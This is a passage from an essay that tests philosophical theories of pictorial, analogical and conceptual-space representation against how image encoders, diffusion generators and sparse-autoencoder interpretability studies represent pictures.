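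| 5. Finite differentiation of what complies | Met for a given screen | Fails for one token, met for a whole grid where condition 4 holds | As above |

The bicycle photograph's pixel grid contains 150,528 numbers, each with one of 256 values. The number of possible grids has more than 362,000 digits, but it is finite. If two grids are identical except that one pixel's blue value is 127 in the first and 128 in the second, no third grid lies between them, so the scheme is not dense by Goodman's test.

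Whether it is a notation is more contentious. John Zeimbekis argued in 2012 that it isn't, because viewers cannot sort the displayed colours into separate classes. They can tell patches of blue 127 and blue 131 apart side by side, but they can't tell blue 130 from either. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, reply that Goodman asked only for a distinction that is possible in theory. A good monitor emits measurably different light for blue 127 and blue 128, and C and C sharp would be different notes even if everyone were tone-deaf. They seem right about Goodman's definition, but their defence works only for one device at a time. 1980s computer screens showed the same image in green or in amber, so what a grid stands for is fixed only once someone has chosen the screen.

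If the grid stands for the bicycle instead of a pattern of light, it no longer meets all five conditions. The same photograph can denote one bicycle on a lost-property notice and every bicycle of that model in a shop's catalogue, which breaks the third condition. Two photographs can show the same bicycle, which breaks the fourth. The fifth fails because real shapes and colours shade into one another. The grid's characters are still as precise as a notation requires, but what they refer to is not.

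Image tokens come from a finite list, the codebook, so they meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on what a codebook entry stands for. Each entry has a fixed class of encoder vectors, those nearest to it, but these are states inside the machine, not appearances. The network that turns image tokens back into pixels usually combines each token with its neighbours, so the same entry can produce different patches of colour in different surroundings, much as the shared code did in Volhejn's pictures of clothes. Different entries may also produce the same patch.

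A single entry therefore stands for no fixed set of appearances. The digit 3 also varies, standing for three in "13" and thirty in "31", and numerals are still precise. But a digit's value depends only on its place, by a rule anyone can state, while a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. The whole grid of tokens is a better unit, because a given grid always produces the same picture if the decoder involves no randomness, although two different grids can produce the same picture after rounding.

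How the **continuous embedding** is classified depends on when two vectors count as the same character. If any difference makes them different characters, a 65,536-bit embedding is one of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible characters. That set is again finite, so it isn't dense. If vectors closer than some small distance count as the same character, A may match B and B match C without A matching C, as with Zeimbekis's blues, and the characters overlap.

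The other three conditions can't be tested, because the vector at the tyre's place in the grid has no agreed compliance class. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) makes a related claim about a small network that maps one word to another. People link the words to the input and output vectors by procedures outside the network, and the paper concludes that the nodes in between are symbols "without declarative designations". Goodman could hardly accept such symbols, because for him to symbolise is to refer. Even a unicorn-picture, which denotes nothing, belongs to a system in which other pictures denote something.

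### Recognition, digital pictures and use

Many philosophers find Goodman's conventionalism hard to reconcile with how easily people understand pictures. Flint Schier, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Picturing and Poe's Ligeia* (2011), called a system iconic if someone who has interpreted any one member can interpret the others, provided they can recognise the objects shown. Richard Wollheim argued that someone who can recognise a picture of a cat, and knows what dogs look like, can recognise a picture of a dog, whereas knowing that *chat* is French for cat doesn't help anyone understand *chien*.

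Conventional systems can have this property too. In guitar tablature, lines stand for strings and numbers for frets, and a guitarist who has learned to read one chord can read others. Tablature is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no convention could work as pictures do. But its rule can be written down, and Goodman never stated one rule that links the marks in a picture to the things it denotes.

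Machines show a similar contrast. A new entry in a language model's vocabulary table needs training before its vector is useful, whereas an image encoder gives a new photograph a usable embedding at once. The sorting of pictures also does not rest only on entrenched labels, since image GPT learned without labels and the probe on it still recovered the categories of most pictures. The pictures evidently have regularities that suit the categories people use, though habit may explain why people use them.

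A picture doesn't have to be dense, since digital photographs are pictures and are not dense. Ben Blumson's *Depictive Structure?* (2011) adds the example of chess diagrams, which can show only finitely many positions. Density doesn't guarantee a picture either. A clock that showed the second, the date and the year by the thickness, colour and shape of its hands would be dense and highly replete, but it would not be a picture.

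Goodman and Catherine Elgin answered in 1988 that density belongs to a scheme, not to a single mark. The same diagram can belong to many schemes, some digital and some dense. The relevant scheme is the full scheme of pictures, of which chess diagrams are a small part. *Words and pictures* (Lee, 1998) reports that Goodman added that he had never defined depiction, but had only proposed an important link between pictures and dense schemes. *When is a picture?* (Scholz, 1993) also holds that any adequate theory must treat being a picture as relative to a system.

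The reply is right that no mark is dense by itself. A mark shaped like an "o" may be a letter, a note or the outline of a coin. But Goodman and Elgin admitted that *every* scheme is part of some dense one. Printed letters, for instance, are part of the scheme of handwriting samples, where each exact shape counts. Unless something determines which larger scheme is relevant, every scheme passes the test. For photographs on a screen, human practice may determine this, because people look at them much as they look at paintings. A network with a fixed input format has no such wider practice, so the only relevant scheme is the finite one it can process.

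Guczalski found a deeper problem. Density requires an order, and Goodman specified one in his second edition: an element between two others must be harder to tell from each of them than they are from each other. This works for lines of different lengths, but it fails for four grey rectangles that vary in both size and shade: small dark, small light, large light and large dark. By Goodman's rule, the small light one lies between the small dark and large light ones, the large light one lies between the small light and large dark ones, and so on round the set. The rectangles form a loop, so they can't be laid out in a line without breaking the rule. Paintings and embeddings vary in far more than two ways, so even an ideal embedding space with no rounding would fail to be dense by Goodman's definition.

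A further objection is that Goodman made his theory for public symbols, which people use. Lee argues that symbols acquire their links to things only through use by communities. *Depictive Structure?* distinguishes an abstract symbol system, which is a pairing of characters with things, from a symbol system in use. Any set of marks can be paired with things in many ways, and something has to determine which pairing actually holds. Human conventions and intentions may do that for paintings, but nobody uses the tyre vector to communicate.

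### Which notions carry over to machines

Goodman's distinction between features that determine which symbol a mark is and features that don't applies well to machines. It requires only a process that responds to some differences and ignores others, which an experimenter can test by changing a feature and observing the result. Finite differentiation also applies, and its advantage over density is that it doesn't require an ordering.

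A finite system cannot be dense in Goodman's sense, but it can have what the philosopher John Kulvicki proposes as a replacement, sensitivity, which requires only that small changes in the relevant features make a difference to which symbol it is. Making a tyre in a picture slightly darker normally changes the embedding slightly, but it often leaves the codebook entry unchanged, because the nearest entry stays the same until the vector crosses a boundary. Sensitivity preserves much of what Goodman wanted from density, and it distinguishes the two encodings better than the words "continuous" and "discrete" do. *Depictive Structure?* disputes that Kulvicki's conditions are enough to define depiction, but comparing encodings doesn't require a definition of depiction.

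Repleteness is less helpful because, although we can count how many features of an input affect the processing, the count doesn't distinguish a picture from a list. *Depictive Structure?* compares a digital photograph with a table that records the colour at each coordinate, and finds neither more replete than the other. Inside a computer, the photograph is already such a table, so its repleteness can't show that the machine represents it as a picture.

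Goodman's theory leaves open whether the vectors in an embedding space denote anything. He assumes that characters stand for things, and his five conditions test how neatly they do so. Nothing in the structure of an embedding space makes one of its vectors denote a tyre, and Goodman deliberately left the origins of reference to historians and anthropologists.

Exemplification applies even less to internal states, because a sample must have the feature it refers to, and the vector for a red patch is not red. It does apply to the pictures that people exchange with machines. A user who uploads a watercolour of a harbour and asks for "another one like this" is using it as a sample, perhaps of the brushwork and the palette. If the system returns a glossy photograph of the same harbour, it has matched the wrong features of the sample, as happened with Mrs Tricias's order.

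## The view that machines represent in picture-like or map-like ways

Goodman classified pictures by the kind of symbol system they belong to. Other philosophers look at how a representation's structure corresponds to that of its subject. On their view, the encoder's 196 vectors for the bicycle photograph could be picture-like even though the vector for a red patch is not red. This depends on whether the vectors correspond to parts of the scene and whether relations among the vectors correspond to relations among those parts.

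### Icons and analogical representations

Charles Sanders Peirce, in *What Is a Sign?* (1894), distinguished three kinds of sign. An icon conveys an idea of something by imitating it, as a drawing does. An index has a physical connection with its object, as a weathercock has with the wind. A symbol, such as the word "bird", gets its meaning from habits of use. One sign can belong to several kinds. A photograph looks like its subject, but only because the way it was made forced it to match the subject point by point, so Peirce counted it as an index as well. He also thought a pure icon gives no information about the world. A drawing of a wheel doesn't show whether any such wheel exists, and a map doesn't help anyone find a place unless something on it ties it to a known locality.

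In Peirce's terms, the embedding of the bicycle photograph is an index, because the photograph caused it. To be an icon as well, it would have to resemble the scene in some way.

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman brought a similar contrast into artificial intelligence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had proposed in 1969 that a program should decide what to do by drawing inferences in a formal language. Sloman (1971), in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a robot could also reason validly with maps, diagrams and models. (A shortened version became a chapter of Sloman's 1978 book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*.)

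Sloman called sentence-like representations Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed them as functions applied to arguments. In "the brother of the wife of Tom", "the wife of" applies to Tom, and "the brother of" applies to the result. The structure of such a phrase need not match the structure of the thing it denotes. Sloman's *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975) gives the example of "the city 53 miles north of Brighton", which denotes London and contains the name "Brighton", although London does not contain Brighton. In an analogical representation, parts stand for parts of the thing represented, and relations between the parts stand for relations in that thing. A map needs no mark that means "north of", because the positions of its marks show which places are north of others.

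This can make some problems much easier. Suppose a dog has to get round a fence to reach its food. On a diagram, a program can draw a straight line from the dog to the food and bend it until it no longer crosses the fence. Moving the dot for the dog also updates all its distances at once, as in Camp's tree diagram of baboons. But analogical methods can be wasteful. If a robot starts in room A and moves between rooms A and B 377 times, a program doesn't need to simulate every move to find out where it ends up, because an odd number of moves always leaves it in room B.

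For Sloman, an analogical representation can be discrete, and it need not match its subject exactly. A list of names in order of height is a discrete example. In a perspective drawing, a mark higher on the page may stand for something higher up or further away, depending on the context.

He added a condition that matters for neural networks. A structure that people can describe as analogical doesn't count as analogical unless the program has procedures that use its analogical features. Conversely, a program could store a picture as a set of Fregean statements, each giving the value at one pair of coordinates, and still use it analogically if it had a good index for finding neighbouring points.

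### From parts to graded differences

Jerry Fodor, who defended the language of thought, accepted that some early stages of perception are picture-like. His test was the parts principle, that every part of a picture represents part of what the whole represents. Either half of the bicycle photograph shows some of the scene, but a random piece of the sentence "a bicycle leans on a wall", such as "cle leans o", represents nothing. Fodor said that sentences, unlike pictures, have a canonical decomposition, a privileged division into words and phrases.

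The principle needs some qualification even for paintings. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023) agrees with the philosopher Piotr Kozak that an arbitrary slice of Philippe de Champaigne's portrait of Saint Augustine is no longer a representation. Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, notes that the paint showing Judas's eyes in *The Last Supper* does so only within the whole picture, and that a matching bit of canvas elsewhere might show the markings on a snake. The principle is even harder to apply to inner states, because a brain event has countless parts, many of them tiny or scattered, and the principle doesn't specify which of them count.

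Christopher Peacocke raised a different problem. Suppose the firing rate of some neurons represents duration. A long duration has shorter ones as parts, but a rate of 50 spikes a second doesn't have a rate of 17 spikes a second as a part. Gross's *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* gives a version with sound, in which more spikes represent a louder noise. Such a code fails Fodor's test even though it is nothing like a sentence.

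Ned Block, whose account Gross discusses, therefore defines iconic representation by graded differences instead of parts, and sets three conditions. First, differences in the representation must respond to differences in the world and to how large they are. Second, changing the representation must change what it represents, by an amount that depends on the size of the change. Third, relations among the things represented must have counterparts among the representations. On a mercury thermometer, for example, "higher than" corresponds to "hotter than". The representation must have the function of meeting these conditions, so an accidental correlation would not be enough.

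Maley's *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* precisely defines a related idea, "analog representation", building on what Jacob Beck and others call mirroring. Some physical magnitude of the representation must vary monotonically with the quantity it represents. In a thermometer, for example, the column for a higher temperature is at least as tall as the column for a lower one. Different values of the quantity can share the same magnitude, so a watch with a ticking second hand is still analog, even though the hand has only 60 positions for all the moments in a minute. The definition therefore doesn't exclude digital computers merely because they round their numbers.

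This view excludes correspondences that exist only on paper. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley imagines pairing 0 °C with a column height of 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm. The heights preserve the order of the temperatures if we invent an ordering that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5, but the column doesn't literally rise as the temperature rises. An experimenter who searches a network's activations for a pattern that fits depth or size has to guard against the same kind of invented match.

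Block's account has trouble with categories, because one thing isn't more of a face than another. Gross considers dropping degrees and requiring only that representations form a space that mirrors relations among categories, as representations of speech sounds might. But this requirement excludes representations with no obvious family, such as a bare representation of something as an object. In a network, a stronger activation for "bicycle" may reflect better evidence for a bicycle, not a greater degree of being one, so an activation that varies smoothly doesn't necessarily represent something that comes in degrees.

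### Maps, and rules for reading them

Maps don't fit neatly into a division between pictures and sentences. Elisabeth Camp asked in *Thinking with maps* whether thought could occur in maps, and in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018) she argues that maps have a structure of their own. A simple map is compositional, like a sentence, because its content depends on its markers and their positions. The link between a marker and its object can also be arbitrary, as when a cross stands for a church. But the markers don't combine as names and predicates do, and the map's structure is holistic rather than hierarchical like a sentence's.

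Camp also explains why we can't identify a representation's format from its information alone. A very long sentence could give the colour of every pixel in a picture, and someone could rebuild the picture from it. Identifying the format requires asking how users of the system extract the information, what other representations the system can produce, and how changing one aspect affects the rest.

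Greenberg (2022) argues in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum* that iconic and symbolic representation differ in the rules that connect signs with contents. Suppose a dial with five settings shows how many gallons are in a tank. Under an orderly rule, the number of gallons is the angle divided by 45, so 0° means none, 45° means one and 180° means four. Under a scrambled rule, 90° means none, 180° means one, 45° means two, 135° means three and 0° means four. Both rules use the same signs and contents, but someone who knows what 0° and 45° mean can work out 90° only under the orderly rule. Under the scrambled rule, they have to learn each setting separately.

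Greenberg calls a rule for interpreting signs symbolic if it lists each sign's content separately and the sign's form plays no part in fixing that content. A rule is iconic if it derives content from form in the same way for every sign. A representation can combine both. On a seating chart, for example, the names are symbolic and their arrangement is iconic. In a perspective picture, the arrangement of colours represents a scene by geometrical projection from a viewpoint. Projection turns three dimensions into two, so Greenberg thinks the picture and the scene need not share a structure, although accounts based on resemblance or exact correspondence require them to.

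### Which layers keep the layout

Many image networks, especially older ones, use convolution. A small filter slides over the image, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the nearby values: y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), where a and b range over a small window. The results form a new grid called a feature map. Moving the bicycle to the right in the photograph moves the corresponding pattern in the feature map the same way. The layout is built into the processing because each filter combines only neighbouring values.

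A Vision Transformer's list of patches with position vectors resembles Sloman's set of statements about coordinates, so whether it counts as analogical depends on how the network uses the positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads draw mainly on nearby patches, which suggests that the network uses nearness, at least in part. Text models also track the positions of their tokens, but words that are close together in a sentence need not stand for things that are close together.

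The answer to Fodor's question changes as the photograph passes through the system:

| Stage | Do parts of the vehicle represent parts of the scene? |
|---|---|
| Early convolutional feature map | Yes. Each value depends on a small window of the image |
| Patch embeddings before attention | Yes. Each vector depends on one patch and its position |
| Grid of codebook tokens | Roughly. Each token has a place, but its effect depends on its neighbours |
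| Patch vectors after many attention layers | Often, but a vector may also carry information from anywhere in the image |
| Pooled embedding | No. One vector stands for the whole image |

These answers count only the places on the grid as parts. Half of the 768 numbers in the tyre's vector don't represent half of the tyre. So the grid, unlike an ordinary photograph, has a preferred division into patches, though any group of whole patches still covers some region of the scene.

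The table's fourth row is the hardest to judge. A vector that depends on its surroundings can still represent the tyre, just as the paint for Judas's eyes represents eyes only in its surroundings. The case is different if the vector has stopped carrying information about its own patch, as Darcet and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In several large encoders, a small share of the patch vectors, mostly in plain background areas, had unusually large values. Probes recovered less information about a patch's position and pixels from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but more about the whole image. When the team gave the network a few extra vectors that belonged to no patch, the unusually large values disappeared from the grid. So at this stage most of the grid may satisfy the parts principle while some places do not.

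Pooling removes the grid. A common method averages the vectors, and the average doesn't depend on their order. The pooled embedding may still contain information about layout, because the individual vectors carried some, but no part of the embedding stands for the left side of the scene. The embedding could still satisfy a graded test, since a slightly darker tyre normally produces a slightly different vector. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* (2025) would object that an orderly family of representations is not enough. A digital thermometer's readings are ordered as temperatures are, but no single reading has a structure that matches what it represents.

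Greenberg's test sorts these stages differently. The language model's vocabulary table is a list with a separate row for each token, whereas the formula z = xE + p treats every patch alike. A grid of codebook tokens is like a seating chart, with arbitrary entry numbers in a non-arbitrary arrangement. The comparison is loose, because Greenberg's rules run from sign to content and an encoder runs from picture to vector. It is unclear how the test applies to the later layers. A trained network applies the same weights to every image, but a calculation with hundreds of millions of learned weights may be closer to a long list of special cases than to division by 45.

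### Depth inside image and video generators

A grid of patches gets its layout from the camera. Two neighbouring patches may show a handlebar and a hill a mile behind it, so a network that keeps the grid preserves the layout of the photograph but not of the scene. Depth is a better test, because it isn't given in the pixels and the network has to infer it. Image generators are especially interesting because they start from noise and have no photograph to copy.

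Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a representation of depth in Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed grid instead of pixels. The model had learned from captioned images without any depth measurements. The researchers generated pictures and used a separate network to estimate how far away each part of the finished scene appeared to be. They then trained linear probes to predict these estimates from the model's activations. The probes recovered depth and also distinguished the main object from the background, even early in generation, when a person could make out little in the noisy image.

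The simplest such probe computes w·h + b from the vector h at each place on the grid, with w and b set by training. If the result rises with depth, then w·h is a magnitude of the sort Maley describes, with one for each part of the scene. But w comes from the experimenter's training of the probe, and the generator may never compute w·h or anything like it. So the probe alone doesn't show that the generator uses the depth information, as Sloman's condition requires.

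Chen and colleagues therefore changed the activations. Keeping the caption and starting noise the same, they shifted either the region marked as the main object or the depth map, adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted map, and let the generator finish. The new pictures tended to follow the shifted maps. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because something in the edited activations affected where things appeared. It also supports the parts principle, since a change at one place in the grid altered the corresponding place in the picture.

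The experiment is weaker evidence for graded mirroring. Moving a depth map also moves the outlines of objects, so the generator may have responded to the new outlines rather than to depth. Adjusting many activations to get a desired probe output can also disturb other information. A better experiment would keep an object's outline fixed while moving the object back in small steps, and check whether shading, blur and overlap changed by corresponding amounts.

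Later work has extended the question to video, where a moving camera reveals more about a scene's shape. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) trained small read-out networks to estimate three-dimensional properties from the internal states of video models. The best video generators did very well, in some cases better than large networks built for three-dimensional tasks, although they had not trained on three-dimensional data. *Geometry Forcing* (2025), by contrast, reported that the internal states of video diffusion models trained only on raw video often lacked three-dimensional structure. The studies may disagree because they used different models and read-outs. A read-out network can also compute some of the geometry itself, and if it combines information from many places and frames, its success doesn't show that each part of the vehicle represents a part of the scene.

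*Geometry Forcing* also intervened on training, pushing a video model's intermediate states towards those of a network specialised in three-dimensional geometry. The resulting videos were more consistent in three dimensions. Geometrical information evidently helps a generator, but this doesn't establish how ordinary generators produce pictures.

None of these experiments meets Greenberg's standard for showing that a system follows a rule. In his view, a system follows a rule only if it gives the right outputs through a process that has roughly the structure of the rule. A generator that followed a rule of projection would need an internal process that uses a viewpoint to relate positions in space to positions in the image. To find one, experimenters would have to change only the represented viewpoint and check that every object in the picture moved as projection requires.

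## The view that concepts are regions in a geometric space

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people's concepts are regions in a geometric space, where the distance between two points stands for how different two things are. On this view, green is a region, and a particular shade of green is a point in it. Neural networks store pictures as points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so several research groups have looked for such regions in those spaces.

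### Colour as a space and colour as a list

In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors starts from the idea that information falls into domains, such as space, force, colour and shape, and that each domain has a geometrical structure. The quality dimensions of colour are saturation, brightness and hue, which is circular. In *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, Sebastian Scholz (2025) describes how researchers build such a space. They ask people how similar pairs of colour patches are, and a program then places the patches so that their distances fit the answers as closely as possible. The axes have no meaning until the researchers interpret them. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in s = e^(−kd), where d is the distance and k controls how fast similarity falls.

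A region is convex if every point between two of its points belongs to it. Gärdenfors argues that a natural concept has to be convex. If two shades are green, for example, so is every shade between them. This helps a learner generalise from a few examples. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) gives colours, tastes and vowels as examples of convex categories. It also connects convexity with prototypes, the most typical members of a category. If people assign each shade to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex.

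Nothing in the predicates RED, GREEN and TURQUOISE makes turquoise closer to green than to red, so a system that used them would need a separate statement for each comparison. On the colour wheel of a typical paint program, by contrast, red is at 0°, green at 120° and turquoise at about 175°, which puts turquoise 55° from green and 175° from red. Subtracting angles compares any two hues in this way, including those that have no name. The wheel is cruder than a psychological colour space, but it works on the same principle. RED-OR-GREEN is also as good a predicate as GREEN in logic, but it is a poor concept in the space because yellow lies between red and green and belongs to neither.

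Scholz points out that a conceptual space is a model of content. Saying that someone has one means that similarity organises what they know, not that the space is literally in their head. An embedding space is instead a space of vehicles, the internal states that carry content. Applying Gärdenfors's theory to a network therefore requires evidence that the distances and regions among its vectors affect what the network does.

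### Features as directions

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually start with a simpler geometry. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature that a network represents has its own direction in the space of activations, and every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Here a is an activation, such as the 768 numbers at one patch. Each d is a vector of length one that gives a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength. The hypothesis also requires that there are far more directions than dimensions, that the directions are nearly perpendicular (so d_i·d_j is close to zero), and that almost all the strengths are zero for any given activation. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. The features seldom interfere much, because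 few are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these directions. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of strengths, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps only the few largest. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by a learned direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖a − zD‖², the squared difference between the activation a and its reconstruction, where z is the list of remaining strengths and D is the table of directions. Since the autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, it reconstructs activations best with directions that recur across many inputs.

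The approach has had some success outside language. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* used linear directions to find concepts in a chess-playing network. It calls linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, but says the method may miss nonlinear concepts.

This account drops much of the language-centred theory. A sum of directions has no grammar. Adding the vectors for red and blue, for example, does not record which patch is on the left. The sum also cannot be true or false. But the account still relies on discrete, repeatable parts. Feature 512 is the same direction in every photograph, it is either active or not, and a researcher can label it without considering the other features. Active features vary in strength, so an activation resembles an unordered list of words with a number beside each.

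### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (ICLR 2026), Fel, Wang and colleagues tried this approach on DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations for 1.4 million photographs to obtain a dictionary of 32,000 directions, which they call concepts. Using eight concepts per vector, the autoencoder reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different features each time they are trained. To make the results more stable, the team required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

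The team then trained linear probes for three visual tasks and calculated how much each concept contributed to each task. Classification, which means naming the main object, drew on a wide range of concepts. For segmentation, which divides a picture into objects and surfaces, the fifty most important concepts were all active along outlines.

The most surprising finding was a type of concept used in classification, which Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. For many kinds of object, one important concept is active on the object itself, while an Elsewhere concept is active on the rest of the picture, but only if the object is present. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, the Elsewhere concept is active on the grass, but it switches off if the experimenters mask the rabbit. The team interprets this as a learned negation, roughly "not the object, but the object exists". They also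 mention a plainer possibility, that the network spreads its evidence for the rabbit across the picture. The plainer reading seems safer, because the masking test does not reveal a separate operator that can combine with any other term, as the word "not" can. Elsewhere concepts also pose a problem for Fodor's parts principle, because the vector at a patch of grass carries information about a rabbit in another part of the picture.

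To study depth, the team altered images to remove some cues and keep others. For instance, one kind of blurring suppressed shadows, while a filter emphasised lines of perspective. The concepts that mattered for depth formed three clusters, which depended on converging lines, on shadows and gradual changes of light, or on transitions between fine and coarse texture. Some concepts mixed these cues. DINOv2 had learned these concepts from flat images alone, without depth measurements.

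The longer 2025 version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* also describes hundreds of concepts that are active only on the registers, the extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. These concepts respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

### Where sparse directions fall short

Several results did not fit the linear hypothesis well. Three concepts were active across the whole collection of images, indicating whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so the code is not sparse throughout. Many directions were also far from perpendicular. Some formed tight clusters, and others came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Such a pair looks like two ends of one scale rather than two independent features.

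The clustering is weaker evidence than it may seem, because weighted averages of real activations cannot spread out as freely as arbitrary directions. A test that did not use the dictionary is more persuasive. In it, Fel and colleagues found that the patch vectors of a single image varied smoothly and followed the shapes of objects. This pattern remained largely unchanged after they removed the information about position, so the similarity between neighbouring patches' position vectors does not fully explain it.

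### From attention heads to regions

The team proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis to explain these patterns. It holds that the vector for an image patch is a sum of points, each from a different convex region whose corners are landmark vectors, or archetypes. Only a few regions contribute to any one patch. The vector for a patch on a rabbit, for example, might be the sum of one point from a region for animals, one from a region for colours and one from a region for textures. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of several regions, which is the set of all points made by adding one point from each region.

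The argument for the hypothesis starts from attention. A head's softmax weights are never negative and sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of its value vectors and lies within the convex region they enclose. The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which moves the corners of the region but leaves the weights unchanged. It then adds the results, so the total is a sum of one point from each head's region.

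Take two heads that work in a plane. The archetypes of head A are (0, 0) and (2, 0). If it gives the second a weight of s, its output is (2s, 0). The archetypes of head B are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so with a weight of t on the second its output is (0, t). Together they produce (2s, t). With s = 0.75 and t = 0.5, for example, the result is (1.5, 0.5). Since s and t must lie between zero and one, the heads can reach only a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. (An actual softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the edges are limits that the heads can approach.)

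Under the linear hypothesis, (1, 0) would be a direction with no end point, and (3, 0) would be a stronger case of the same feature. The two heads can't produce (3, 0), because head A would need weights of 1.5 and −0.5. This difference matters for steering, in which researchers push an activation along a feature's direction to change the network's behaviour. If concepts are landmarks in bounded regions, steering should work until the activation reaches the landmark and then stop helping. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why steering's effects often level off or reverse when researchers push harder.

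The rectangle also shows a limit on what researchers can learn from activations. Three heads could produce the same rectangle if two of them each covered the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the third covered the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Someone who saw only the final vectors could not tell which arrangement had produced them. To find the original regions, they would need the attention weights or other information from inside the layer.

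The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish the full hypothesis. An attention head computes new value vectors for each image, so the corners of its region move from one image to the next, whereas the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. A transformer layer also adds the output of attention to the existing vector and processes the result further.

Fel and colleagues call their experimental support preliminary. In one test, they described the patch vectors of an image as weighted averages of about ten archetypes and matched the accuracy of a sparse autoencoder. That is impressive for such a restricted description, although the method had the advantage of choosing new archetypes for each image. In another test, they drew straight lines between patch vectors and found that the lines soon left the area where real vectors occur, while paths from neighbour to neighbour stayed close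 to it. They count this as support for the hypothesis, but under its simplest version the straight lines should have stayed inside the area, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex. The result fits better if different images draw on different groups of regions, which the team allows, because the area would then combine several such sums and need not be convex.

### Convexity in images, sound, movement and text

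Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested convexity more directly, using two measures, in a study from the Technical University of Denmark, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (preprint 2023; journal version in *Nature Communications*, 2025).

The Euclidean measure takes two activations that the network assigned to the same class and places ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. It feeds these points through the remaining layers and counts how many end up in that class. The graph measure allows for curved regions. It links each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two members of a class, and counts how many of the activations in between belong to that class. A banana-shaped region can score highly on the graph measure even though a straight line between its tips runs outside it.

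The team applied both measures to five kinds of data. With random labels, the graph score was about one divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| Recordings of spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| Movements of the wrist | convolutional network | 4 | about 0.25 |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | about 0.125 |
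| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | about 0.05 |

In all five, the real classes scored well above these baselines before and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), which generally raised the scores. Photographs showed less convexity than the other data, but they had by far the most classes, so the figures do not show that vision is less convex than hearing. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as suggesting that convexity "might be a fundamental property" of machine learning.

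The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, because almost any sensible grouping would beat random labels. A harder comparison would use orderly but unnatural classes, such as "rabbits and bicycles". The way the network chooses a class also mathematically guarantees that the final layer is Euclidean convex, so only the earlier layers provide evidence on that measure. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier to recognise afterwards, as Gärdenfors's account of learning would suggest. But the correlations were only 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6% of the variation.

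In a follow-up study, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision transformers correlated with how well the networks matched human behaviour. The comparison with people is closer to Gärdenfors's own subject, the similarities people perceive.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Thomas Fel also helped lead a study at Goodfire, a company that investigates the inner workings of networks. The study's aim was to replace the single direction as the basic unit of description. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun explain the idea with the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine. One number for "how much tree" cannot capture these differences.

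A block-sparse featurizer gives each concept a block of several directions. Each activation uses only a few blocks, but the strengths of the directions within those blocks can vary freely. The overall size of a block's strengths measures how strongly its concept is present, and their proportions indicate which variety of the concept it is.

The technical paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), first tried the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The featurizers recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The artificial data suited the method by design, so these results mainly confirm that it works when its assumptions hold. Sparse autoencoders also do not necessarily lose the shapes, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026)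 found that researchers could sometimes reconstruct them afterwards from the pieces.

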